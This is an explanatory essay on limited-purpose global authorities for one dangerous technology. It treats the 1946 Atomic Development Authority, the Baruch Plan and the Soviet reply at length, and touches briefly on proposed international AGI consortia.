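# Global authorities limited to one dangerous technology

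## What is a limited-purpose global authority, and which objections is it meant to escape?

A limited-purpose global authority is an international body with binding power over one field, such as atomic energy or the most advanced artificial intelligence, and no general power to govern. The people who propose such bodies usually think some technology is too dangerous to leave to separate states, but they either fear a world government or do not expect one. In 1946 a board of consultants to the US State Department proposed that a single international agency own and run every dangerous atomic activity in the world. Since 2023 several writers have similarly proposed that only a consortium of governments be allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

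### The dilemma behind the idea

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his scenario, even a ban that nearly everyone obeyed would have failed, because a handful of extortionists or nihilists could still have destroyed cities.

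Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means that states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, that no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and that people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

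States raise the same difficulty as individuals. A treaty in which each government promises not to build a weapon works only while all of them keep the promise, and a government that secretly breaks it may gain a great deal. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that received the proposal in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). In its covering letter, the committee compared two kinds of agency. The first would only police national atomic programmes, which would otherwise be restrained only by a pledge not to use atomic energy for war. The committee thought this offered "little hope" of security. It preferred an agency that had its own work to do as well as powers of inspection.

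If one defector can cause a catastrophe, voluntary agreement looks too weak. But a power able to stop any defector anywhere sounds like a world government. Bostrom accepts that someone who values living in a sovereign state might still reasonably choose world government over something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. Advocates of a limited-purpose authority hope to avoid that choice.

### Sovereignty, world government and a list with one entry

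The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means the right to command and be obeyed, not just the power to force compliance. A sovereign state has the final say over its land and people, with no authority above it.

Ford's *Sovereignty* (1998) reports the traditional view that sovereign authority must be absolute, perpetual and indivisible. If that were right, a limited-purpose authority would make little sense. It would either stand above states, which would then no longer be sovereign, or stand below them and be unable to bind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a holder of sovereignty can be supreme over some matters within a territory and not over others. Many members of the European Union, for example, decide their own defence policy but run their currencies and trade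 policy jointly with EU authorities, under EU law. The theorist Alan James objects that sovereignty is either present or absent. The encyclopedia's answer is that supremacy does not come in degrees, but the range of matters it covers can be wide or narrow. On that view, a state could hand over the final say on uranium and keep it on everything else.

World government is a global authority with general power to make and enforce law over states or individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes the idea as all humankind united under one common political authority, and cites a minimum list from the legal scholar Richard Falk:

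- compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, according to law;
- complete disarmament of states and regions;
- a global power to legislate, with the means to enforce its laws;
- some form of centralised leadership.

A limited-purpose authority makes and enforces rules only in its own field. It does not judge border disputes, take away countries' ordinary armies or lead nations in other matters.

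A limited-purpose global authority is like a federal government whose constitution gives it only one power. In a unitary state such as France, the national parliament can legislate on almost any subject, and local councils have the powers that national law gives them. The US Constitution instead lists the powers of Congress, such as coining money and declaring war, and reserves the rest to the states or the people. Valid federal law on those listed matters overrides state law. American courts can strike down a federal law that exceeds the listed powers, and a global authority would need some equivalent.

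A plan's label is a poor guide to how much power the plan would create. In 1946, Albert Einstein called for a "world government" that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. These powers are few, but a body that alone held the world's offensive weapons could probably impose its will on any issue.

Bodies with a single task are already common. In *The Basic Set-Up*, the political scientists Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) distinguish general-purpose organisations, which build on some sense of community among peoples, from task-specific ones, in which even very different states can work together on one problem. They tested their account on 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010. Their distinction gives advocates of a narrow authority some reason to hope that a shared task could take the place of a shared identity. But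 they also point out that any international organisation is a form of collective rule, which the people under it may experience as rule by foreigners. That feeling is likely to be stronger when the task concerns a weapon, or a technology on which a state thinks its survival depends.

### The charge of tyranny

One objection to a global power is that its abuses could not be escaped or corrected. Its subjects could not leave, no other state could resist it, and there would be no freer country to copy or receive help from. This objection assumes only that power is sometimes abused, so it applies even if the founders have good intentions.

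Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the objection to world government in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that separate states, though prone to war, were better than their fusion under one overwhelming power. He argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush the seeds of good and finally collapse into anarchy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this combines the fear of an all-powerful world government with the fear of a powerless one. Kant still regarded a world republic as the rational ideal, but he recommended a federation of free states as a substitute, which would keep the peace without acquiring the powers of a state.

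Scholars disagree about why Kant feared that a world state would be despotic. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), locates the danger in a world state established by coercion. Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), replies that Kant thought most civil societies began in violence, so violent origins cannot be what makes a state despotic. Fang instead traces the danger to two conditions that would persist even if the world state began peacefully. First, Kant held that a state needs wealth to be powerful and that wealth depends on its subjects' freedom, so rulers with no rival states would lose a strong reason to leave their subjects free. Second, the world state's affairs would be so remote from daily life that few people would follow them closely enough to criticise them.

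If coercion is the problem, a limited authority that all states join freely escapes Kant's objection. But if Fang is right, their initial consent gives little protection, and a specialised technical agency might attract even less public attention than a world parliament.

Later writers have mostly developed the objection that nothing would exist outside a world government. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, notes that when a single state stagnates or turns bad today, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technology and example may encourage reform. None of this would work against a bad regime that covered the whole world, although he adds that a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within itself. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also argues that people could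 not "vote with their feet" by emigrating.

The theorist Kenneth Waltz expected a world government to pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of states. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought such a government would need authoritarian methods just to hold together unless the people it governed formed a real community.

### The charge of infeasibility

This charge, that states will not consent to a higher power and that nobody can compel the strongest of them, is older than Kant. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent alliance, with a congress to judge their disputes, and jointly wage war on any prince who defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan rational but hopeless. He argued that the princes would never agree to it voluntarily, so only a revolution could bring it about, and the revolution might do more harm at once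 than the federation would prevent over centuries.

Organised movements for world federation grew up after the Second World War, but Soviet leaders dismissed Western proposals as attempts to impose American capitalism on everyone else. The political theorist James Burnham concluded that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest. By contrast, Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, argues that a world state is inevitable because more destructive weapons and states' struggle for recognition will push them towards it. Even if he is right that states are heading that way, a world state may come too late to control a technology that is already dangerous.

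Critics also say that world government is unnecessary because sovereign states can cooperate without one. That objection is weaker here, since anyone who accepts the dilemma already thinks ordinary cooperation is not enough.

The charges of tyranny and infeasibility are hard to answer together, because an answer to one can easily strengthen the other. A body that can compel the strongest state has the unrivalled power that Kant feared, but if that state is free to refuse, it can defect.

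### Five ways to limit an authority

Proponents hope that a narrow remit, meaning a short list of matters on which the authority may lawfully act, eases both problems. States would keep their courts, armies, taxes and borders, so people would still have governments to appeal to and countries to move between. States would also give up less, so they might agree. How well this works depends on what "limited" means, and the word can mean at least five things.

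- By subject. The founders name a field, such as atomic energy, and everything outside it stays with states.
- By activity within the subject. The authority controls only some of what people do in the field. Acheson's committee liked the 1946 plan partly because the agency would take over only the activities dangerous to international security and leave other research as free as possible. For AI, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, draw the line with a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations that go into training a model, and would let narrow AI flourish. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a suggestion to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research.
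- By the kind of power. An authority may own an activity and run it, license others to run it, inspect them, or punish them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as people usually call the 1946 document, chose ownership: the agency was to own or lease the world's uranium and thorium wherever they occur in useful quantities.
- By duration. The authority lapses, or its members renegotiate it, at a fixed time. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty that would give way to permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.
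- By who may overrule it. This could be a court, a vote of members or a single state with a veto. In the same Forethought plan the United States holds 52 per cent of the votes and can decide most questions alone, but major decisions need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

Three of these limits each remove a quality that the older theory gave to every sovereign. An authority limited by subject is not absolute, one limited in duration is not perpetual, and one that can be overruled is not indivisible. But a plan can be narrow in one respect and sweeping in another. The 1946 agency would have had only one subject, but its power over that subject would have been the strongest kind, that of an owner who excludes everyone else. Forethought's project would be temporary, but it would cover a technology able to do essentially every economically useful task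 that people do.

An authority's remit can also expand beyond what its founders agreed, which is called remit growth, whether through new law, generous interpretation of the old law, or practice alone.

### Three cases and one question

In March 1946, Barnard and colleagues proposed the Atomic Development Authority (ADA), an agency that would own and run all dangerous atomic activities. They also hoped the attempt would establish new patterns of cooperation that states could extend to other fields.

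Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government is just one kind of singleton. A minimal singleton would perform a few background tasks, such as guaranteeing security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life.

An AGI consortium is a body through which several governments jointly develop AGI, usually with an exclusive right to do so. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium and a ban on all advanced AI development outside it, but they explicitly don't address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

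All three plans depend on the claim that a power can be global and binding in one field without becoming a world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a serious reason to doubt this. It argues that if AI capabilities rose fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain such a lead over everyone else that it became a world government, whatever its legal form. A treaty might confine such a project to one technology, while that technology gave it power over everything. A narrow remit answers the charges of tyranny and infeasibility only if it limits the power that people fear and the sacrifice that states refuse to make. The question for each plan is whether its remit does this or only shortens the list of subjects the authority governs, which would hide both problems.

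## How would the Atomic Development Authority have worked?

A five-man board of consultants designed the Atomic Development Authority. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power and flood-control agency. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and three executives, from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. Soon after their first meeting, in January 1946, they decided that the most they could do was describe several possible schemes without recommending any. But by the time they reported in mid-March, Barnard and colleagues write, they agreed completely on the essentials of a single plan. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) names Oppenheimer as the main author of their report.

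### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants unanimously rejected the idea of a treaty against atomic weapons enforced by international inspectors, which was what most people had in mind in 1945 and where the consultants themselves had started.

Their technical objection was that peaceful and military atomic work have most of their steps in common. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that engineers must separate from the common form, or plutonium, which forms inside a reactor fuelled with uranium. In 1946 the United States had separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. But a country that wants only electricity also mines uranium and runs reactors, and those reactors make plutonium too. An inspector would therefore see much the same plant whether the government wanted electricity or bombs.

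Inspectors would have had to watch every stage from ore to weapon, since no single checkpoint seemed reliable enough. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant run by a national government. Such a plant separates uranium-235 by pushing uranium gas through fine barriers. Besides accounts and measuring instruments, the inspectors would have had to check on people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. They would also have seen some industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find all this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

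They also doubted that good people would become inspectors. The job consisted mostly of auditing and looking for signs of bad faith, and they compared the likely recruits to the "prohibition squads" that had enforced the American ban on alcohol. Such a force would soon fall behind the science, and inspectors cannot search sensibly for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. To keep up, they would have to know as much as the plants' operators, some of whom might be hiding their discoveries.

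The consultants gave even more weight to the political effects. Every inspection implies that the inspected state may be lying. Diplomats might tolerate that, but foreign officials questioning ordinary citizens would cause trouble at home as well as abroad, and sooner or later someone would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of doing so. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme. The consultants concluded that as long as states could lawfully run dangerous plants, their rivalry would overwhelm any inspection system, however ingenious.

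The consultants were well informed, but they had no working example of atomic inspection to test this forecast against, and later experience only partly supports it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, owns no mines or power plants and works mainly through regulation and oversight, and many states have let its inspectors in. But Summerscales also lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received help with peaceful atomic energy and later turned their programmes to weapons, which is the kind of diversion the consultants feared.

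### The case for ownership

The consultants still thought inspection was vital, but they wanted to reduce it to a manageable scale. To do this, they proposed an operating monopoly, in which the Authority would run the dangerous activities itself instead of watching governments run them.

Under this rule inspectors would no longer need to discover anyone's intentions. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so a mine opened by anyone else would already be a violation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light" that needs no further evidence. It would also be illegal for anyone else to build a plutonium reactor, or to take any step towards building one, whatever its stated purpose. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to follow the ore through refineries and reactors to learn whether any had been diverted.

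A state could still try to hide a forbidden plant, and the consultants admitted that camouflage or a remote site might make any one plant very difficult to find. But a secret programme big enough to matter in war would need mines, refineries, reactors or separation plants, and weapons factories, and they thought an effort so large, with so many unusual parts, could not stay hidden.

That confidence depended partly on geology. In 1946 experts believed that rich uranium ores occurred in few places, and control of the ore was to be the Authority's first line of defence. Summerscales reports that by the 1950s prospectors had found uranium to be more abundant, and control of the mines no longer looked workable. The argument from the size of the plants did not depend on the ore in the same way, but the consultants warned that it might not last either. The Oak Ridge plants were huge and used enormous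 amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants, but wrote that "it is not a law of nature".

A monopoly also had advantages that even a better inspectorate could not have provided. States could no longer lawfully compete for uranium, which would remove one reason for them to fear each other. Because the agency would design reactors and survey ore fields itself, it would know the newest methods before a cheat could exploit them. It would also offer scientists worthwhile work. The consultants had in mind something like the airlines of the time, which attracted able young people because the business was growing.

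In *Atomic Explosives* (May 1946), Oppenheimer argued that the overlap between peaceful and military work would help an international authority. If atomic energy had no peaceful use, he wrote, states could ban everything, including uranium mining, and send inspectors to enforce the ban. He doubted that even this would work, because the inspectors' job would be so "dreary, sterile, and repressive" that the agency would lack the skill and endurance to do it. Peaceful uses would give the agency a reason to exist besides prohibition. On this view, a limited-purpose authority needs productive work, because a remit confined to preventing harm may be too narrow to succeed.

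### What the Authority would own and run

The Authority would have been a United Nations agency, created by a charter that each member state ratified. Its legal powers would have resembled those of a large company and a regulator combined. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists powers to own and lease property, mine, manufacture, do research, license, inspect and sell.

The Authority would have begun with raw materials, owning or leasing the deposits, working all the mines, running the refineries and holding the stockpiles. It would have sold by-products such as radium and vanadium through ordinary commercial channels. Its geologists would have surveyed the world continuously for new deposits. The consultants hoped that the Authority would need access to fewer regions as the surveys ruled some out, but they insisted on a permanent right to return to any region when new knowledge made that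 worthwhile. The plan also covered thorium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself but can yield a material that explodes if a fairly large amount of uranium is used to start the process. Control of thorium was therefore a safeguard in case some uranium escaped the Authority's control.

The Authority would also have built and run the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium-235. The consultants thought these were probably the most dangerous operations, because they produce the material for bombs. The reactors also give off a great deal of heat. Existing American reactors did not run hot enough to generate electricity from it, so the Authority would have had to design ones that did. It could then have handed over electricity or steam at the plant, leaving each country to decide how to distribute and use it.

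The Authority's third monopoly was to be research on atomic explosives. The consultants included this research in a plan for getting rid of atomic weapons because they thought ignorance was dangerous. If someone discovered a way to make a bomb from a material that everybody considered harmless, the Authority had to be the first to know. Oppenheimer thought the Authority should study such weapons but not make or keep them, as some people had proposed an international agency should do. He gave two reasons. First, a weapon that destroys whole cities kills the innocent along with the guilty, so it is of no use to a police force. Second, wherever the agency kept its finished bombs, the host country would be tempted to seize them for the immediate military advantage.

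Other work would have stayed with states and private bodies, under the Authority's licence. The Authority would have kept ownership of all uranium, thorium and fissionable material (material whose atoms split in a chain reaction) and leased some of it out in denatured form, adulterated to make it a poor explosive. A laboratory that wanted a research reactor would have submitted its design for approval and advice, then received a licence and a lease. The Authority would have dealt with national governments, which would have passed the materials on to their citizens. It would also have checked power reactor designs for spaces where an operator could later insert raw uranium or thorium, which the reactor would turn into bomb material. One suggested precaution was to use structural parts made of iron or lead that could not be removed.

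Because the Authority would have owned the material, its staff would have had a right to enter any building that used it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes much of this inspection as a by-product of other work. An engineer would visit a licensed power station to help its operators and would notice if something was wrong. Research staff would do the same when they visited laboratories. The Authority could also choose methods that made checking easier, for example by not mining an ore deposit whose output would be difficult to audit. The consultants planned no large inspection force except for raw materials.

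The Authority might also suspect violations at places it had no right to enter. Barnard and colleagues suggested that it then take its evidence to an international body such as the International Court. If the judges found the evidence adequate, they would ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. Barnard and colleagues thought this intruded little enough on national sovereignty to be practical, but admitted that it raised many questions. An obvious one is what would happen if the government refused. A refusal would be suspicious, but it would not be a plain violation like an unauthorised mine, so the old problem of judging a state's good faith would return at the sites that mattered most.

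The Authority would have acquired these powers in stages, taking control of raw materials first, then of production plants, and last of work on explosives. The United States, which was then the only country with the bomb, would have released its secrets as each stage required them. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures, needed for the negotiations, might save as much as a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build atomic weapons. The plan set no date by which the United States had to stop making bombs. The consultants left the timetable to negotiation because they thought it might determine whether states accepted the plan, but not whether the plan could work.

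### The line between safe and dangerous work

The consultants did not give the Authority control of the whole field because a complete monopoly "would be hard to live under", as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it. They thought it would disrupt industry in the United States and elsewhere, and that its restrictions might eventually lose the scheme the public support it needed. They also expected it to cause, to a lesser degree, the same irritation, suspicion and deceit that had made them reject inspection.

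The consultants therefore needed a test of what was dangerous. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after subtle alterations. The problems were obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon from it. Uranium mining was therefore dangerous, even though a miner is a long way from having a bomb. An activity was safe if, with a minimum of supervision, it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators wanted. The consultants sorted activities as follows.

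| Activity | Class | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Separating uranium-235 | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting the plutonium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Anyone |
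| Running small reactors for research or for making radioactive materials | Safe | States and private bodies, under licence |
| Running power reactors on denatured material | Safe, but nearer the line | States and private bodies, under licence and with regular visits |

The last row mattered most to industry. The power reactors in that row would have produced between 100,000 and 1,000,000 kilowatts, and could have run only on material that the Authority's dangerous reactors and separation plants had already made. The consultants calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. If atomic power became important, the Authority would therefore own roughly half of it. The Authority could have become one of the world's largest producers of electricity, even though its charter would have limited it to the dangerous part of a single subject.

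The line itself was not permanent. The consultants expected new discoveries to move it, and they made reviewing it one of the Authority's duties.

### Denaturing and its limits

Much of what the consultants called safe depended on denaturing. Isotopes are forms of an element that behave alike chemically but differ in the atomic nucleus. To denature uranium-235 or plutonium, engineers would mix in another isotope that spoils it as an explosive but does little harm to it as reactor fuel. No ordinary chemical process can remove the added isotope. A thief would need a separation plant similar to those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants thought that a state that diverted the material from one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

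The press emphasised denaturing more than the consultants had. Time magazine called their sentence on it the "heart & soul" of the report and wrote that the effectiveness of the whole plan depended on it. On 9 April 1946 the State Department (1946) published a correction signed by twelve scientists from the American bomb programme, including Oppenheimer. They denied that denaturing alone could make a system of control adequately safe. In some cases the added isotope would make a bomb much weaker but would not prevent one. Building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. But a state that already had working plants could do it in some months, so it would be unwise to count on even a year unless it was reasonably certain that no plants were hidden.

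Oppenheimer added his own qualification in May. He wrote that the consultants had "perhaps unhappily" used the single word denaturing for a set of differences between what reactors need and what bombs need. He thought nobody could make a bomb from natural uranium, which can run a power plant, and he was fairly confident that even considerably enriched uranium would make too poor an explosive to be worth the effort. Engineers could make plutonium a weak and awkward explosive, but they could stop it from exploding altogether only at prohibitive cost. He thought these differences might keep a group of individuals from building a bomb, but would do so little to deter a state already running a full atomic industry that relying on them would be "a most dangerous illusion". He still thought that denaturing, combined with restrictions on the design and operation of certain reactors, would let states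 operate those reactors under control short of a monopoly.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, state that denaturing as the plan meant it is not technically possible, though people believed in it at the time. This is too sweeping for uranium. Most power reactors today burn uranium that contains only a few per cent of uranium-235, which nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further. The criticism is serious for plutonium, and the scientists' own statements of April and May already pointed towards it. The plan could have survived without denatured plutonium, but the Authority would have had to take over the reactors that used plutonium or watch them much more closely. Either course would have brought it nearer to the all-embracing monopoly that the consultants thought people would not tolerate.

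### What would happen if a state seized the plants

The Authority was to have no army. Its plants would have stood on the territory of states that did have armies, and the consultants did not think the Authority could defend the plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* allows for a United Nations guard, but one that "could be little more than a token".

The consultants relied on geography instead. In 1946 Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, and other countries' only protection from atomic attack was American good intentions or secret programmes of their own. The consultants wanted the charter to include a plan for spreading the Authority's mines, plants and stockpiles so that no country gained an advantage from those on its soil, which they called a strategic balance. Dangerous plants would have been assigned to countries to maintain this balance, not to meet demand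 for electricity, though a host country could have chosen the site within its borders. Licensed power stations could have gone wherever they were most useful, perhaps through competitive bidding, in which countries poor in coal, oil and water power would have offered the most.

If a host country sent soldiers to seize the Authority's reactors and stores, the guards could not stop them, but the whole world would know at once. The country would find no bombs, because the Authority would make none. The Authority would also keep its stocks of nuclear material as small as sensible engineering allowed, and most of the material would be denatured or too dilute for weapons. The country would still have to run the plants for its own purposes, purify the product, and design and build bombs. The consultants estimated that it would need a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect the outcome of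 a war.

Meanwhile, the other states have similar plants on their own territory, which they can take over to start making bombs too. Or they can attack with conventional forces before the first state has finished. The consultants left the choice to these states, "alone or in concert", and their sketch of the charter did not list punishments. But Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised American plan in June 1946, called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

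Secret preparation before the seizure would upset this balance. If the seizing state and its rivals each need twelve months to build an arsenal, and the rivals take a month to react, the seizing state is ahead for only one month. But if it has secretly built a small separation plant and the working parts of its bombs beforehand, it may need only five months, and its lead grows to eight. The twelve scientists had given much the same warning about denatured material. The strategic balance would therefore have protected states only if the Authority was also good at finding hidden work.

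The consultants promised an end to insecurity only for "the major powers". Not every country could have had a reactor complex, so a small state without one would have depended on stronger allies if a neighboring country seized the Authority's plants. Spreading the plants would also have left more countries able to build bombs if the scheme collapsed. The consultants accepted that risk because they did not expect the American monopoly to last without the scheme. They expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and the United States would still have had plants on its own soil if the plan broke down during the transition. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, little more than three years after the consultants' report.

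The same arrangement would also have reduced the risk of tyranny. The Authority would have had no troops or bombs, so it could not have conquered anyone, and any large state that hosted its plants could have ended its control by force within a day. But this would also have made the Authority weak against the strongest states. The consultants planned carefully for a government seizing the plants, but said little about the Authority's own staff misusing them.

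### Oversight and the fear of centralisation

The consultants proposed that an organ of the United Nations, "perhaps the Security Council itself", exercise everyday control of the Authority, in roughly the way that committees of the US Congress and the Bureau of the Budget oversaw American government agencies. States would also have stayed in contact with the Authority through everyday licensing and through their own nationals on its staff, whom it was to recruit with geography in mind.

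Congress can cut an agency's budget by majority vote, but in the Security Council any one of the five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. A single great power could therefore have stopped the Authority if it needed the Council's approval to act, or protected it from the others if it was free to act until the Council restrained it. The consultants did not say what voting rule the Council would use on such questions. They left the detailed measures to whoever wrote the charter, and said only that none of the problems of accountability seemed insuperable. The veto soon became a main point of dispute between Washington and Moscow.

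To keep the Authority small, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommends a deliberate effort to leave as broad a range of work as possible in national and private hands. The consultants feared that too much centralisation might make "the price of security seem too high". For example, the Authority's reactors could have supplied the world with radioactive isotopes for medicine, but the consultants wanted states and private firms to make them wherever they safely could. They hoped that competition and regular contact with outside scientists would prevent "bureaucratic inbreeding".

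These were sensible aims, but they depended heavily on the Authority's restraint. It was supposed to stay small, but it was also to be the best-informed body in its field, and its advice would have carried great weight whenever anyone asked whether an activity was still safe. The consultants thought the charter would have to settle which changes to the line needed the approval of individual states, which needed only the approval of a United Nations organ, and which the Authority could make alone. They regarded this as one of the most difficult problems and did not attempt to solve it.

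### "A world government" for atomic energy

The consultants' report describes the Authority mostly in engineering and business terms. Oppenheimer explained the plan's political meaning in his article of May 1946. He agreed with advocates of world government that there could be no permanent peace without it, that international control was incompatible with absolute national sovereignty, and that no authority could control atomic energy if a veto could halt it. He doubted only that anyone could achieve all this directly and in full. The consultants had proposed, he wrote, that in the field of atomic energy "there be set up a world government". In that one field, states would renounce their sovereignty, international law would apply, and nobody would have a legal veto.

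He thought that such a thing could be created in a world of sovereign states only by conquest, which destroys sovereignty, or by states giving up part of their sovereignty. The plan asked for a renunciation "sufficient, but not more than sufficient" to let the Authority do its work. Oppenheimer saw this narrow remit partly as a starting point. He described setting up the Authority as a step that, "once learned, can be repeated", and shared the hope expressed in the consultants' report that the pattern would spread to other fields.

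Any nation, small or great, could have prevented the Authority from being created by refusing to ratify its charter. A nation that joined could also have ended the Authority by withdrawing or failing to carry out its obligations, because the Authority presumably could not have survived a veto over its main provisions. But while it existed, Oppenheimer wrote, it would provide, "in its field, the international sovereignty" that so many people had come to think necessary.

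## Why was the atomic authority never created?

When the consultants finished their report, the United Nations already had an Atomic Energy Commission to negotiate over it. The General Assembly had set up the Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its twelve members were Canada and the states on the Security Council. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the Commission's terms to a deal made in Moscow in December 1945. The Soviet Union wanted the Commission to answer to the Security Council, where it had a veto. The United States wanted the work to proceed by stages, so that it would not have to release weapons information before safeguards existed. Both sides got what they wanted, but the veto and the stages later became obstacles to agreement.

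### What Baruch changed

President Truman made Bernard Baruch the American negotiator in March 1946. Baruch was a financier in his mid-seventies whom senators trusted, and he promised them not to disclose anything without safeguards or agree to anything without Congress's consent. He resented the publication of the consultants' report because he feared it would reduce him to a "messenger boy".

The plan that Baruch presented to the Commission on 14 June 1946 kept the idea of an international authority that would own or control every dangerous atomic activity, but it weakened the authority's control over mining. Baruch's team preferred to license private mines instead of having the Authority work them all. He proposed giving it "dominion" over raw materials, which meant that it would own all the uranium and thorium produced, but national and private operators could still mine them. Wu concludes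 that the consultants' technical arguments could not overcome American ideas of sovereignty and private property.

Baruch's main addition was punishment. The consultants had said nothing about how states should punish a violator, because they thought this was a political question. Baruch wanted the Security Council to punish violations without any permanent member being able to veto the decision. An American memorandum listed the offences:

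- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence.

It also suggested that the treaty might count some preparations for an atomic attack as an "armed attack", which would give other states the right to act in self-defence under the UN Charter.

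Baruch thought the consultants' plan would only provide warning of a violation, and that the warning would come too late. He estimated three months to a year of warning, compared with the consultants' estimate of a year or more, and expected new technology to shorten it. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that terror alone would not stop anyone from using the bomb. He also expected the violator to be the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and the Soviet Union had already used its veto often in the UN's first months.

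Wu also suggests a more personal motive. Baruch had wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, but James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, told him this would be "a serious mistake". Because Baruch had to confine himself to atomic energy, he may have wanted control of it to be as strict as possible.

Baruch's proposal to limit the veto reversed American policy. When governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, Washington insisted on a veto because it would not let other countries order American troops into action. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that all the great powers would still vigorously oppose losing the veto over the use of force. Baruch was therefore asking Moscow to give up a protection that American senators wanted to keep for their own country, although only on atomic energy.

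### Acheson's reply

Dean Acheson and the consultants unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties when they met his team in mid-May 1946. David Lilienthal, the consultants' chairman, conceded that their plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that nobody could have absolute security. *Oppenheimer on Ending the Nuclear Arms Race* (Baratta, 2024), also published by the Global Governance Forum, describes Acheson's response when Baruch's team pressed for something stronger.

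Acheson replied that there were only two ways to go further: collective security, with a treaty binding every nation to go to war against a violator, or world government, which would treat all wars as civil wars. He thought the first meant little and the second didn't mean a "damned thing". He later explained that any government depends on the "emotional, spiritual acceptance" of 95 per cent of its people, and that government does not work when 20 per cent refuse to go along. His examples were American strikes and British rule in Ireland, Palestine and India.

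The Soviet Union alone had more than 5 per cent of the world's population, so by Acheson's percentages its refusal would have been enough to make a world government fail. Those percentages were a rule of thumb, however, and many governments have survived the hostility of a fifth of their people.

His reply also raised a problem for any limited-purpose authority. Such a body can monitor a single field and warn its members, but punishing a great power requires the ability to defeat it in a war, which would not be confined to that field. Either the member states fight, and the authority depends on their willingness to do so, or the authority has its own forces, strong enough to beat any state. The consultants had avoided the problem by leaving the response to states. Baruch reintroduced it, and his only means of enforcement was a vote in the Security Council, which had no army.

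### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a proposal that created no authority. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each government would pass laws to punish its own violators. Two committees would then study the exchange of scientific information and ways to make sure states complied.

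The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, before anyone had agreed how to check that others were not building them. The Soviet Union itself recognised that a second agreement, on control, was not guaranteed. Wu quotes a historian who thought Soviet statements on the form of control were "deliberately vague".

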